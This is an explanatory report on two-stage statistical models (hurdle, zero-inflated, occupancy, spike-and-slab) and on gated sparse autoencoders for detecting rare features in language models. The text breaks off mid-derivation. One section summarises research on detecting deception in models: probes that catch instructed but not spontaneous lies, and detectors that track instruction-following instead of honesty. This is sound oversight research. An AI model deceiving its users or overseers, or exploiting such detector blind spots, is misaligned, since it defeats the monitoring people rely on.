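# Two-stage models for detecting rare features inside language models: deciding presence first, then strength

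## Why separate whether a feature is present from how strong it is?

A two-stage model measures a quantity that is usually zero by first deciding whether it is present and then estimating how much of it there is. Statisticians use such models for data like daily rainfall, where most days are dry and the amount of rain varies greatly among wet days. Researchers who study the inside of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, have built tools with a similar division. These tools detect features, which are properties of the text or of the model's own state that the model represents internally. Most features are absent most of the time. For example, few passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and even fewer come from an assistant that is trying to mislead its user.

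### Features as overlapping directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for each token, the activation vector, often thousands of entries long. Much of the work on reading these vectors treats each feature as a direction in the space they occupy. The activation vector h is then a sum of feature directions w, each multiplied by the strength f of its feature:

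h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A feature that is absent has strength zero and adds nothing.

A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store more features than that. Each feature in their synthetic data was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random strength between 0 and 1. When the features were usually present, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important of five features and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the network stored extra ones along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This works because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with one another.

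Features sometimes interfere with each other. The simplest score for a feature is the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) split this score into the feature's own signal, cross-talk from every other feature whose direction overlaps, and a residual from the part of the activation that the sum of feature directions leaves out. When the feature is absent, its own signal is zero but the cross-talk and residual remain, so the score is rarely exactly zero.

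For example, suppose five feature directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon in a plane, so neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, each feature's score equals its overlap with A: 1 for A itself, 0.31 for each of its two neighbors, and −0.81 for each of the other two. Setting negative scores to zero correctly marks those last two as absent. But a neighbor would also score 0.31 if it were the only feature present, at strength 0.31, so its score alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

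Larger spaces make each overlap smaller but contain many more features. With d unit-length directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))), known as the Welch bound. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.0156. If 300 other features are present at strength 1, and their overlaps are about this size with random signs, the score of an absent feature has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.27. If the scores are normally distributed, a cut-off at half strength would flag the feature on about 3 percent of the tokens where it is absent. Real overlaps are not random. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that directions close to each other tend to stand for related things, so false alarms are most likely for features related in meaning to one that is present.

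Some rule therefore has to turn the score into "present" or "absent", and such a rule helps more as features get rarer. Shi and colleagues consider two features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension, each present with probability p. A linear formula recovers at most half of the variance in either feature, whatever p is. A rule that sets negative readings to zero is wrong only when both features are present, and at p = 0.01 it recovers about 99 percent of the variance.

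### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Researchers don't know a trained model's feature directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a set of directions by reconstructing each of the model's activation vectors from only a few active units out of a large set. Many papers call these units features, but a unit may not match a real feature of the model, so we call them latents.

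In the version Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder computes the activity of latent i from an activation vector x as

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is a learned list of weights, bᵢ is a learned offset (the bias), and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The quantity inside the brackets is the pre-activation. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the latents' own directions dᵢ:

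x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where c is another learned offset. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂, plus a penalty λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖ that charges for activity and so pushes most latents to zero. The team trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In each of them fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the originals.

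ReLU uses one number, the pre-activation, both to decide whether a latent is present (the number is above zero) and to set its strength. In the pentagon, the bias that silences A's neighbors is −0.31, and applied to A it lowers a true strength of 1 to 0.69. The penalty on activity also lowers strengths, an effect known as shrinkage. A separate first stage, the gate, can reject any score up to 0.31, so that the second stage, the magnitude, can give A its full strength of 1. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gated SAE, one of the designs built for this purpose, as separating selection from the estimation of magnitude. The gate would still miss a neighbor truly present at 0.2.

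Real latents show the same ambiguity at low strength. Templeton and colleagues used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade how well about 1,000 activations of each of several latents matched a proposed description. Strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weak ones also occurred on references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The team could not say why, but suggested that strength might represent confidence that the bridge is the topic, that weak activations might mark related ideas, or that interference or flaws in the SAE might be responsible. They also found that rounding small activations down to zero could make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error, which amounts to adding a crude gate afterwards.

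A closed gate does not prove that a concept is absent. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an SAE may spread one concept over several latents, or that a specialized latent may activate in place of a broader one on some inputs. The activation vector can then contain the information while the latent with the obvious label stays at zero.

### Counting the errors

Any rule for deciding whether a feature is present can flag tokens that lack it or miss tokens that have it. The table covers 10,000 tokens, 100 of which have the feature, and uses the half-strength cut-off from the 4,096-dimension example. That cut-off wrongly flags about 3 percent of the tokens without the feature and, by symmetry, misses about 3 percent of the tokens that have it at strength 1.

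| | Feature present | Feature absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 97 | 297 | 394 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 9,603 | 9,606 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of tokens where the feature is present, here 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent. Recall is the share of those tokens that the rule flags, 97 of 100, which leaves a false negative rate of 3 percent. The false positive rate is the share of feature-absent tokens that the rule flags, 297 of 9,900, or 3 percent. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that have the feature, 97 of 394, or about 25 percent. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one column, but precision uses both, so it falls when the feature gets rarer even if the rule stays the same.

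A detector classifies a feature as present when its score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and recall, so a detector's error rates depend on the threshold chosen. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) counts deception as the positive class, sets thresholds to reach chosen levels of recall between 60 and 99 percent, and reports the false positive rate at each.

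### Three things a "deception feature" might mean

Calculating any of these rates requires someone to judge whether the feature is truly present. This is easy for a bridge, but for deception the answer depends on which of several quite different properties the label refers to.

A latent may respond to text about deception, such as a thriller or a news story on fraud. Templeton and colleagues found latents for treacherous turns and for biding one's time, whose strongest examples included lines about revenge and companies that break promises. The team warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) supports this warning with its finding that latents automatically labelled with terms such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive in most of the transcripts in which a model lied during a game.

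A detector may instead respond to an instruction to deceive. Much of the research data consists of instructed lies, because telling a model to lie is the easy way to get them. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed lies with lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, told when a scenario merely gave it a reason to. The directions for instructed and spontaneous fabrication were only partly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 means identical and chance gives about 0.01. Luikham also trained linear probes (linear classifiers fitted to labeled activation vectors) to sort responses into fabrication, omission and honesty. A probe trained on instructed responses recognized every instructed fabrication but only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications, while a probe trained on spontaneous responses recognized 92.5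 percent of the spontaneous ones.

Lie-detection probes can also respond to whether the model followed an instruction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built test items in which the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false answer follows it. For example, the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and its reply is either "(13)" or "[11]". Many existing probes tracked compliance or how likely the response was, and each of the eight they examined failed at least one of three such tests.

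Safety researchers worry most about a model's own intent to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A poker player's bluff qualifies, but a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice probably does not, since it may be answering by reflex, without considering what Alice will believe. Role-play is harder to classify. Given a scenario in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the President, Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture between lines of dialogue, which reads more like fiction writing than an attempt to fool anyone. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, reports experiments on two model families in which deceptive-looking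 behavior arose without the mechanism proposed to explain it.

Careful test design can rule out some of these readings. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test set where the honest and deceptive answers are byte-for-byte identical and only the surrounding context differs. A difference in score on this set cannot come from the wording of the answer, but it could still come from the context, so a good result does not by itself establish intent.

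### What rarity changes

In a million tokens, a feature present on one token in a hundred appears about 10,000 times, while a feature present on one token in a million appears about once. Having so few examples makes it harder to learn a direction, set a threshold and measure recall. Rarity also affects SAEs, even though they need no labels. Templeton and colleagues found that chemical elements mentioned often in the training data almost always had their own latent, while rarely mentioned elements did not.

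How scarce examples of deception are depends on what counts as deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a data set of 65,000 examples with paired truthful and deceptive responses, all written or generated for the purpose. Luikham needed unprompted lies, got few fabrications, and dropped a third category, distortion, because spontaneous examples were too hard to produce. In one experiment, Luikham pushed the model's activations away from deception and measured how many fabricated answers became honest. The reported rates of 96.55 and 86.2 percent are consistent with a sample as small as 29 scenarios. With 29 positive cases, a detector that misses one lie in ten on average would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching them all.

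The practical question is whether deciding presence first and strength second helps with features this rare and, if so, where to set the gate. Elhage and colleagues and Shi and colleagues have already related superposition to compressed sensing, the recovery of a mostly zero signal from few measurements. A literature search found no paper that fits a hurdle or zero-inflated regression, the standard statistical models for data with many zeros, to language-model features. The comparison with those regressions, the pentagon scores, the 4,096-dimension estimate and the table of counts are new to this report.

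## What do hurdle, zero-inflated and spike-and-slab models each say about a zero?

Suppose volunteers visit ponds on spring evenings, listen for three minutes and write down how much toad calling they hear. Most entries are zero. Some ponds have no toads, some have toads that happened to stay quiet, and at others the evening may have been slightly too cold for calling. Statisticians have different models for these explanations, and the models differ in whether a zero can be recorded when toads are present.

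### Tobit: a zero is a low score

The economist James Tobin published the oldest of these models in 1958. According to *Tobit Models* (Amemiya, 1982), Tobin used data on 735 households to explain how much of their income they spent on durable goods. Some households had bought nothing, and spending cannot go below zero, so a straight line fits the data badly.

For the ponds, let y be the seconds of calling heard on a visit, and let z be a list of measured conditions such as air temperature and type of habitat. Tobit gives each visit a hidden index y*:

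y* = z·β + u

y = y* if y* > 0, and y = 0 otherwise

Here β is a list of weights, one for each condition, and u is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The probability of hearing any calling is Φ(z·β/σ), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a.

In a Tobit model, a zero means only that the index was low. The same weights set both the chance of calling and its amount, so a condition that makes calling more likely must also make it last longer. Tobit cannot represent a case where toads live in fewer lakes than marshes but call just as long wherever they live. A ReLU latent has the same structure, with its pre-activation as the index.

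Ordinary regression on all the entries, including zeros, underestimates the effects. Amemiya cites a result by Greene that when the conditions follow a normal distribution, every slope shrinks in proportion to the share of positive entries. If volunteers heard calling on one visit in a hundred, the fitted slope for temperature would be about a hundredth of its actual effect on the index.

### Hurdle: a zero is a failure to cross

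Cragg (1971), in *Some Statistical Models for Limited Dependent Variables*, loosened the link between the two decisions. In the new models, as Cragg explains, the size of a non-zero outcome can depend on different variables or parameters from those that set the probability of a zero. One version, now called a hurdle model, has these two parts:

P(y > 0) = Φ(z·γ)

g(y) = φ((y − z·β)/σ) / (σ Φ(z·β/σ)) for y > 0

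The weights γ determine how likely a visit is to cross the hurdle from silence to calling, and g describes the amount of calling on visits that cross it. φ is the bell-shaped density of the standard normal distribution. Dividing by Φ(z·β/σ) makes the probabilities of all positive amounts add up to 1. Habitat can now have a large weight in γ and none in β. If γ equals β/σ, the model reduces to Tobit. In 1986, John Mullahy extended hurdle models to counts by using a count distribution with zero removed for the second part.

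Fitting a model usually means choosing the parameters that maximize its likelihood, the probability it gives to the data. For a hurdle model the logarithm of the likelihood is

log L = Σ log(1 − Φ(z·γ)) + Σ log Φ(z·γ) + Σ log g(y)

where the first sum runs over the zeros and the other two run over the positive entries. Only γ appears in the first two sums, and only β and σ appear in the third. A statistician can therefore fit the hurdle to all the entries and the amount to the positive ones, in two separate regressions, and get the same answer as by fitting everything together.

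Amemiya shows that Tobit's likelihood also factors into a part for the sign of the index and a part for its positive values. But β/σ appears in both parts, so fitting the first part alone loses information by ignoring the amounts the volunteers know. If Tobit's assumption is right, a long chorus on a warm evening helps to locate the point at which calling begins, but in a hurdle model it does not. With 100 positive entries among 10,000, the hurdle model's amount equation is fitted to only those 100, and their sizes do not affect the hurdle equation.

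It is sometimes possible to test whether the extra equation is worth having. The topmodels software guide *Zero-augmented models* describes a test for the presence of a hurdle in count data, which applies only if both parts of the model use the same variables and the same count distribution. Equal coefficients in the two parts would then mean that one ordinary count model is enough.

A hurdle model treats all zeros alike. If a visit to a pond records no toads, the count has not crossed the hurdle from zero to a positive number, and the model does not indicate whether the pond had toads.

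### Zero-inflated: a zero can come from either of two sources

*Zero-Inflated Poisson Regression, With an Application to Defects in Manufacturing* (Lambert, 1992) analyzes counts of soldering defects on circuit boards from an experiment at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Many areas of the boards had no defects. One explanation was that small, unobserved changes moved the equipment back and forth between a perfect state, where defects hardly ever occur, and an imperfect state, where they are possible but not inevitable. Under this explanation, a defect-free area could come from either state.

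The imperfect state follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. With mean μ, it gives a zero with probability e^(−μ). If a share s of cases is in the perfect state, then

P(y = 0) = s + (1 − s)e^(−μ)

P(y = k) = (1 − s)e^(−μ)μᵏ/k! for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Both s and μ can depend on measured conditions, each through its own equation. Zeros from the perfect state are structural zeros, and those from the Poisson process are chance zeros.

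Now let y be the number of separate calls heard at a pond. A pond without toads gives a structural zero, and a pond with toads gives a Poisson count. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a silent pond has toads after all:

P(toads | y = 0) = (1 − s)e^(−μ) / (s + (1 − s)e^(−μ))

Suppose 900 of 1,000 ponds have no toads, and the other 100 have toads that make one call per visit on average. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, volunteers will hear nothing at about 37 of the 100 ponds with toads. They will record 937 zeros in all, and 37 of those, or 3.9 percent, will come from ponds with toads. The next table repeats the calculation for other values.

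| Mean calls per visit where toads live | Ponds with toads that stay silent | Silent ponds that have toads, if 10% of all ponds do | Silent ponds that have toads, if 1% of all ponds do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 8.3% | 0.82% |
| 1 | 37% | 3.9% | 0.37% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.55% | 0.05% |

The rarer toads are, the more likely it is that a pond with a zero count has none. But the share of ponds with toads that still give a zero count depends only on μ, so in the middle row it is 37 percent however rare toads are. Similarly, a detector for a rare feature can be right about nearly every token it leaves unflagged and still miss a third of the tokens that have the feature.

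A hurdle model fits these data equally well if 6.3 percent of visits cross the hurdle and the number of calls on those visits follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 from which zero has been removed. It then gives every possible count exactly the same probability as the zero-inflated model does. But it has no parameter for toads that are present and silent, so it can't estimate how many zeros come from visits where toads were present. The zero-inflated model can estimate this only by assuming that the Poisson curve fitted to the positive counts also holds at zero, and nothing in the data confirms that assumption.

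Two equations also help explain an average. In Lambert's data, boards with one type of surface and thin solder averaged about as many defects as boards with another type of surface and thick solder. The first group was more often in the perfect state, while the second had fewer defects when in the imperfect state, so an engineer would try to improve them in different ways.

### Occupancy models: what a second visit adds

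Ecologists face the silent-pond problem too, but they can visit the same pond repeatedly. In *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) proposed a model with two unknowns. The first is ψ, the probability that a species lives at a site. The second is the probability of detecting the species on each visit to an occupied site, written here as r and assumed to be constant.

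One visit per pond cannot separate ψ, the share of ponds with toads, from r, the chance that volunteers hear toads that are there. The chance of hearing toads at a pond is ψr, so hearing them at 20 ponds out of 100 could mean that 20 ponds have toads and volunteers always hear them, or that 50 ponds have toads and volunteers hear them 40 percent of the time. A second visit to each pond makes it possible to estimate both. If volunteers always heard toads that were there, no pond would have toads recorded on only one visit. Say they hear toads on both visits at 8 ponds, on one visit at 24 and on neither at 68. The expected ratio of ponds with one detection to ponds with two is 2(1 − r)/r. Setting it equal to 24/8 gives r = 0.4, and then ψ = 0.08/0.4² = 0.5. An estimated 18 of the 68 silent ponds therefore have toads, but the data don't identify which ones.

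More generally, K visits to an occupied pond all fail with probability (1 − r)^K, and a pond with no detections in K visits contributes

ψ(1 − r)^K + (1 − ψ)

to the likelihood. This has the same form as Lambert's formula for a zero, with (1 − r)^K in place of e^(−μ). The difference is in where the miss rate comes from. Here the blanks at ponds where volunteers did hear toads on some other evening supply it, so it does not rest on the shape of a Poisson curve. At r = 0.4, five visits miss an occupied pond 7.8 percent of the time, and a pond that stays silent throughout has a 7.2 percent chance of being occupied.

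Multiplying the miss probabilities is valid only if visits to an occupied pond are independent. Suppose volunteers hear toads on 80 percent of visits to half of the occupied ponds, and never hear them at the other half because of a noisy road. The average detection rate is still 40 percent, but five visits now miss half of the occupied ponds. MacKenzie and colleagues let detection vary with measured conditions such as temperature, and left unexplained variation between sites for later work. Independence is also hard to achieve in language models. Recomputing a score from the same activation vector gives the same number, so a second "visit" would have to use another token or another detector, and its errors may well coincide with those of the first.

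MacKenzie and colleagues tried the method on records from volunteers at 29 wetland sites in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of them (34 percent), over an average of 8.9 visits per site. The model estimated that toads lived at 49 percent of the sites, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. For spring peepers, a frog the volunteers heard at 83 percent of sites, the estimate was only slightly higher, at 85 percent.

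In simulations, the estimates were reasonably unbiased with five or more visits and a detection probability of at least 0.3. At lower detection probabilities, estimated occupancy was sometimes 100 percent, because the data were not enough to distinguish sites without the species from sites where it was missed. Each simulated species lived at 50, 70 or 90 percent of sites, so the simulations did not test how the method performs for a species that lives at 1 percent.

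The model also assumes that nobody records a species that is not there. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, 2011) points out that ecologists had paid less attention to such false positives than to misses. False positives matter a great deal for a rare species. Suppose 10 ponds in 1,000 have toads, and volunteers hear them on 40 percent of visits to those ponds but mistake another sound for a toad on 1 percent of visits to empty ponds. One round of visits finds 4 of the 10 ponds and wrongly flags about 10 others. If a pond counts as occupied once anyone reports a toad there, five rounds find about 9 of the 10 but wrongly flag about 49 others. Recall rises from 40 to 92 percent, while precision falls from 29 to 16 percent.

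### Spike-and-slab: a zero is a belief about a hidden quantity

In the models so far, a positive entry proves presence, except for false positives in the occupancy model. Many instruments, though, can give a positive reading when nothing is present. A microphone left at a pond picks up wind and traffic, so its reading is almost never exactly zero, and a low positive reading may come from an empty pond. Likewise, cross-talk from other features keeps a feature's score away from zero, even when the feature is absent.

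A spike-and-slab model places the zero in the hidden quantity, and not in the reading. Toby Mitchell and John Beauchamp introduced it in 1988 to choose variables for a regression. An analyst with dozens of candidate predictors may believe that most have no effect. The model expresses this as a prior, a probability distribution for each effect before seeing the data, with a narrow spike at zero and a wide, low slab. George and McCulloch (1997), in *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection*, restate a version they had published in 1993:

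θ ~ N(0, v₀) with probability 1 − π

θ ~ N(0, v₁) with probability π

Here θ is the effect, N(0, v) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v, and v₀ is much smaller than v₁. The prior probability that the effect belongs to the slab is π, which the data update to a posterior probability.

The width of the spike defines what counts as absent. If v₀ is zero, the spike is a single point and absent means exactly zero. George and McCulloch warn that with enough data the model will then include any non-zero effect, however small. A spike with some width treats effects too small to matter as absent, so the analyst has to decide what size matters. Malsiner Walli (2011) compares the two kinds of spike and explains that in a regression, leaving out a predictor with a real effect biases the estimates, and keeping one with no effect makes them less precise.

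For the microphone, let θ be a pond's true level of calling and let the reading be θ plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. Nine ponds in ten have no toads, so the spike is a point at zero with probability 0.9. The slab is the positive half of a normal distribution with standard deviation 3. The probability that toads are calling is 3.4 percent after a reading of 0, 8 percent after a reading of 1, which is still below the prior of 10 percent, and 80 percent after a reading of 3.

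### Passing doubt from the first stage to the second

A simple two-stage method is to label each case as having the feature or not, then measure strength only among the cases labeled as having it. This loses no information in a hurdle model, where we can observe directly whether an entry is above zero, but it leads to errors when presence is hidden.

In the example of the 1,000 ponds, the 100 ponds with toads produce 100 calls, and volunteers hear something at 63 of them. If an analyst assumes the silent ponds are empty and averages over the rest, the mean is 100/63, or 1.59 calls per pond, which is 59 percent above the true mean of 1. The estimated share of ponds with toads is also too low, at 6.3 percent instead of 10 percent.

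Lambert's fitting method alternates between two steps, without making a yes-or-no decision about any pond. The first step computes the probability that each zero is structural under the current estimates. The second refits both equations, counting each zero toward the Poisson equation in proportion to its probability of being a chance zero. At the correct values, each of the 937 zeros has a weight of 0.039, so together they count as 37 ponds, and the mean becomes 100/(63 + 37) = 1. Both this mean and the estimated share of ponds with toads are correct.

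The same distortion affects continuous scores. Under Tobit, the average of the positive entries for given conditions is

z·β + σ φ(z·β/σ)/Φ(z·β/σ)

The second term arises because only visits with favorable noise get above zero. At a pond where z·β is exactly zero, the positive entries average 0.8σ. Amemiya describes a remedy by James Heckman, who first estimated the probability of a positive entry and then used it to calculate this term for the second regression. The first stage can still make a hard decision as long as the second stage accounts for how the cases were selected.

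A spike-and-slab model includes the uncertainty about presence in each estimate. When the reading at the pond is 3, the expected level is 2.7 if toads are calling, a little less than the reading because some of it is probably noise. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that the pond is empty lowers the expected level to about 2.2. A yes-or-no rule would report either 2.7 or 0. The estimate of 2.2 has the smaller squared error on average, but it describes neither an empty pond nor an occupied one, so the more useful answer depends on the purpose.

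Tracking all this uncertainty can take a lot of computation. With n candidate predictors there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of present and absent, and George and McCulloch consider it feasible to evaluate all of them only when n is below about 25. For larger n, they sample combinations at random, using a method designed to draw the probable ones most often.

The presence stage can also be much harder to learn than the strength stage. Lambert ran 2,000 simulations with 25 observations each. About half the observations were zeros, and 23 percent of those zeros came from the Poisson distribution by chance. The average coefficient estimates for the Poisson equation, which models strength, were 1.48 and −2.12, close to the true 1.5 and −2. The average estimates for the equation governing structural zeros, which models presence, were −6,449 and 9,370, while the true values were −1.5 and 2. Most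 of this error came from a minority of runs in which the data could not determine that equation's coefficients. With 100 observations, the averages were close to the true values.

### Do extra zeros need a process of their own?

A single process can produce many zeros if ponds differ in how much their toads call, so a large number of zeros does not by itself show that some of them are structural. The usual model for this variation is the negative binomial distribution, which lets the Poisson mean vary from case to case according to a gamma distribution. With mean m and shape k, the probability of a zero is (k/(k + m))ᵏ. A smaller k means more variation.

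The 1,000 ponds averaged 0.1 calls per pond, with 93.7 percent zeros. A negative binomial with m = 0.1 and k = 0.082 has the same average and share of zeros, but it assumes that every pond has toads, most of them extremely quiet. It predicts 42 ponds with one call and 13 with two, while the zero-inflated model predicts 37 and 18. These differences are small enough that a survey of 1,000 visits could favor the wrong model by chance. Yet the zero-inflated model implies that 3.9 percent of the silent ponds have toads, while the negative binomial implies that all of them do.

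Lambert tested this kind of alternative on the soldering data, which had 675 counts, 81 percent of them zero. The most complex ordinary Poisson model predicted only 71 percent zeros and too few large counts. Lambert then let the defect rate vary randomly between boards, which gives a negative binomial model. Its log-likelihood was −674.2, better than the −700.4 of a Poisson model with the same equation for the mean, but much worse than the zero-inflated model's −511.2. The negative binomial model still predicted too few zeros and too many areas with one to three defects.

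The comparison was somewhat uneven, because all 27 areas of a board shared the random variation, while the zero-inflated model had 17 coefficients to vary the chance of a perfect state from area to area. Better evidence came from an earlier run of the experiment at another factory, with older practices and different equipment, where there were few zeros and a plain Poisson model fitted well. When Lambert analyzed the new data with a Poisson model, the effects of some factors changed from the earlier run, but with the zero-inflated model, the effects within the imperfect state agreed well with it.

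By contrast, Deaton (1984), in *Statistical Models for Zero Expenditures in Household Budgets*, was surprised to find that for many goods the evidence pointed to fewer zeros than Tobit implies, and did not find a convincing explanation.

Biologists have had the same argument over single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each of thousands of cells. Most of the counts are zero. Many early methods treated a large share of these zeros as "dropouts", where the instrument missed an active gene, and modeled them with a separate process. Critics replied that when the method tags each molecule to avoid counting it twice, ordinary sampling already predicts most of the zeros, and real differences between cells can explain much of the remainder. In control samples where every droplet receives the same RNA solution, any zeros beyond those expected from sampling must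 come from the measurement.

In sparse autoencoders, the number of zeros is even weaker evidence, because training penalizes activation and so creates many of the zeros itself. Checking whether a latent's zeros hide a feature that is present requires text already labeled for that feature.

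## How do sparse autoencoders separate the gate from the magnitude?

The penalty that switches off most of an SAE's latents also weakens the ones that stay on. In 2024, several teams redesigned the encoder to avoid this. Each design partly separates deciding whether a feature is present from estimating how strong it is.

### Why a penalty on activity shrinks strengths

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate shrinkage with an SAE that has a single latent. The latent's direction has length 1, the feature is present at strength 1, and the penalty λ is also 1. Training minimizes the squared error plus the penalty, which for an output f is

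(1 − f)² + f

A perfect reconstruction, f = 1, has a loss of 1. At f = 1/2 the loss is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which is the minimum. The trained SAE therefore outputs half the true strength, even though it could reconstruct the input perfectly.

For a feature with true strength v, the best output is v − λ/2, or zero if v is below λ/2. The penalty therefore sets a threshold at λ/2 and also subtracts λ/2 from every strength above it. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 comes out as 4.5 and one of strength 0.6 comes out as 0.1, so weaker features lose a larger share of their strength.

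To check trained SAEs for shrinkage, the team calculated γ, the number by which the rebuilt vectors must be divided to bring them closest to the originals. A γ of 1 means no bias, and a lower γ means shrinkage. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an open Google model with 7 billion parameters, a ReLU SAE with about 10 active latents per token had a γ of 0.77. At layer 6, seven of the nine ReLU SAEs listed showed no shrinkage, with a γ above 1, but fewer than a quarter of the latents in those seven were still in use, so their training had probably failed in other ways.

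### The Gated SAE

A ReLU encoder needs the penalty to keep most latents off, but the penalty does nothing useful for the strengths of those that are on. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore gave each latent two scores, one for the gate and one for the magnitude:

Gᵢ(x) = eᵢ · (x − c) + aᵢ

Mᵢ(x) = ρᵢ eᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Mᵢ(x)) if Gᵢ(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the activation vector, c is the decoder's offset, and eᵢ is the latent's list of encoder weights. Both scores use the same weights, which is called weight tying. They differ only in their biases, aᵢ and bᵢ, and in a positive scale factor ρᵢ, so the Gated SAE has two more parameters per latent than a ReLU SAE. An untied version would have a second full list of weights for each latent.

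The training loss has three parts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(Gᵢ(x)) + ‖x − x̂′‖²

The first part of the training loss is the usual reconstruction error. The second applies the sparsity penalty only to the gate scores, so it no longer penalizes magnitude.

The loss needs its third part because the gate is a step function. Training adjusts each parameter by following the slope of the loss, and a step is flat everywhere except at the jump. The first part of the loss therefore has no slope with respect to the gate's bias aᵢ, and the penalty on its own would keep lowering that bias until the gate never opened. To counter this, the team added an auxiliary task in which the decoder must also rebuild x from the positive gate scores, producing x̂′. If a gate score that helps rebuild x falls to zero, the error in x̂′ increases.

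The penalty shrinks the gate scores, and a decoder trained on them would adapt to strengths that are too low. The auxiliary task therefore uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so this task does not change the decoder's weights. Running the decoder twice adds about 50 percent to the computation in each training step.

In the one-latent example, the gate score settles at v − λ/2, the same value as the ReLU SAE's output. But the Gated SAE uses only the sign of this score. The gate opens when v exceeds λ/2, and the magnitude path then outputs v in full, so a feature at strength 1 comes out as 1.

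### One threshold or two

A ReLU has other problems besides shrinkage. An appendix to the same paper describes a feature whose score is noisy because other features overlap with it. The feature is present in half of the inputs. Its score is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is absent, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present.

A ReLU latent with cut-off t and scale m outputs m(z − t) for any score z above t, so t determines both when the latent fires and the point from which it measures strength. A cut-off of 0 gives the right strengths, but the latent fires on half of the inputs without the feature. A cut-off of 1 removes most of these false positives but subtracts 1 from every true strength. Doubling the output corrects the average but also doubles the differences between strengths, so scores of 1.5 and 2.5 become 1 and 3.

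The appendix uses two numbers, a threshold t and an origin d. The latent fires when the score is at least t, and it then outputs the score minus d. With t = 1 and d = 0, the latent outputs zero for scores below 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The rates and errors in this table follow from the two distributions, assuming the true strength equals the score when the feature is present and zero when it is absent.

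| Rule | Fires when absent | Fires when present | Outputs for scores of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, cut-off 0 | 50% | 100% | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.25 |
| ReLU, cut-off 1 | 16% | 98% | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.53 |
| ReLU, cut-off 1, doubled | 16% | 98% | 1, 2, 3 | 0.27 |
| Threshold 1, origin 0 | 16% | 98% | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.21 |

The separate threshold has the lowest error in the table, but the improvement is limited because the remaining false alarms come through at full strength. A ReLU with a cut-off of 0.5 and its output multiplied by 4/3 does about as well, with an error of 0.20, but it fires on 31 percent of the inputs without the feature, about twice as many as the separate threshold does. The main benefit of the second number in this example is therefore fewer false alarms at about the same error. The appendix presents the example as an aid to intuition, with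 numbers that were not optimized or checked against a real model.

### Why a tied gate is a JumpReLU

With tied weights, the two-path encoder reduces to a single score and a threshold. The gate opens when

eᵢ · (x − c) + aᵢ > 0

Multiplying by ρᵢ, which is positive, and adding bᵢ − ρᵢaᵢ to both sides gives

ρᵢ eᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ > bᵢ − ρᵢaᵢ

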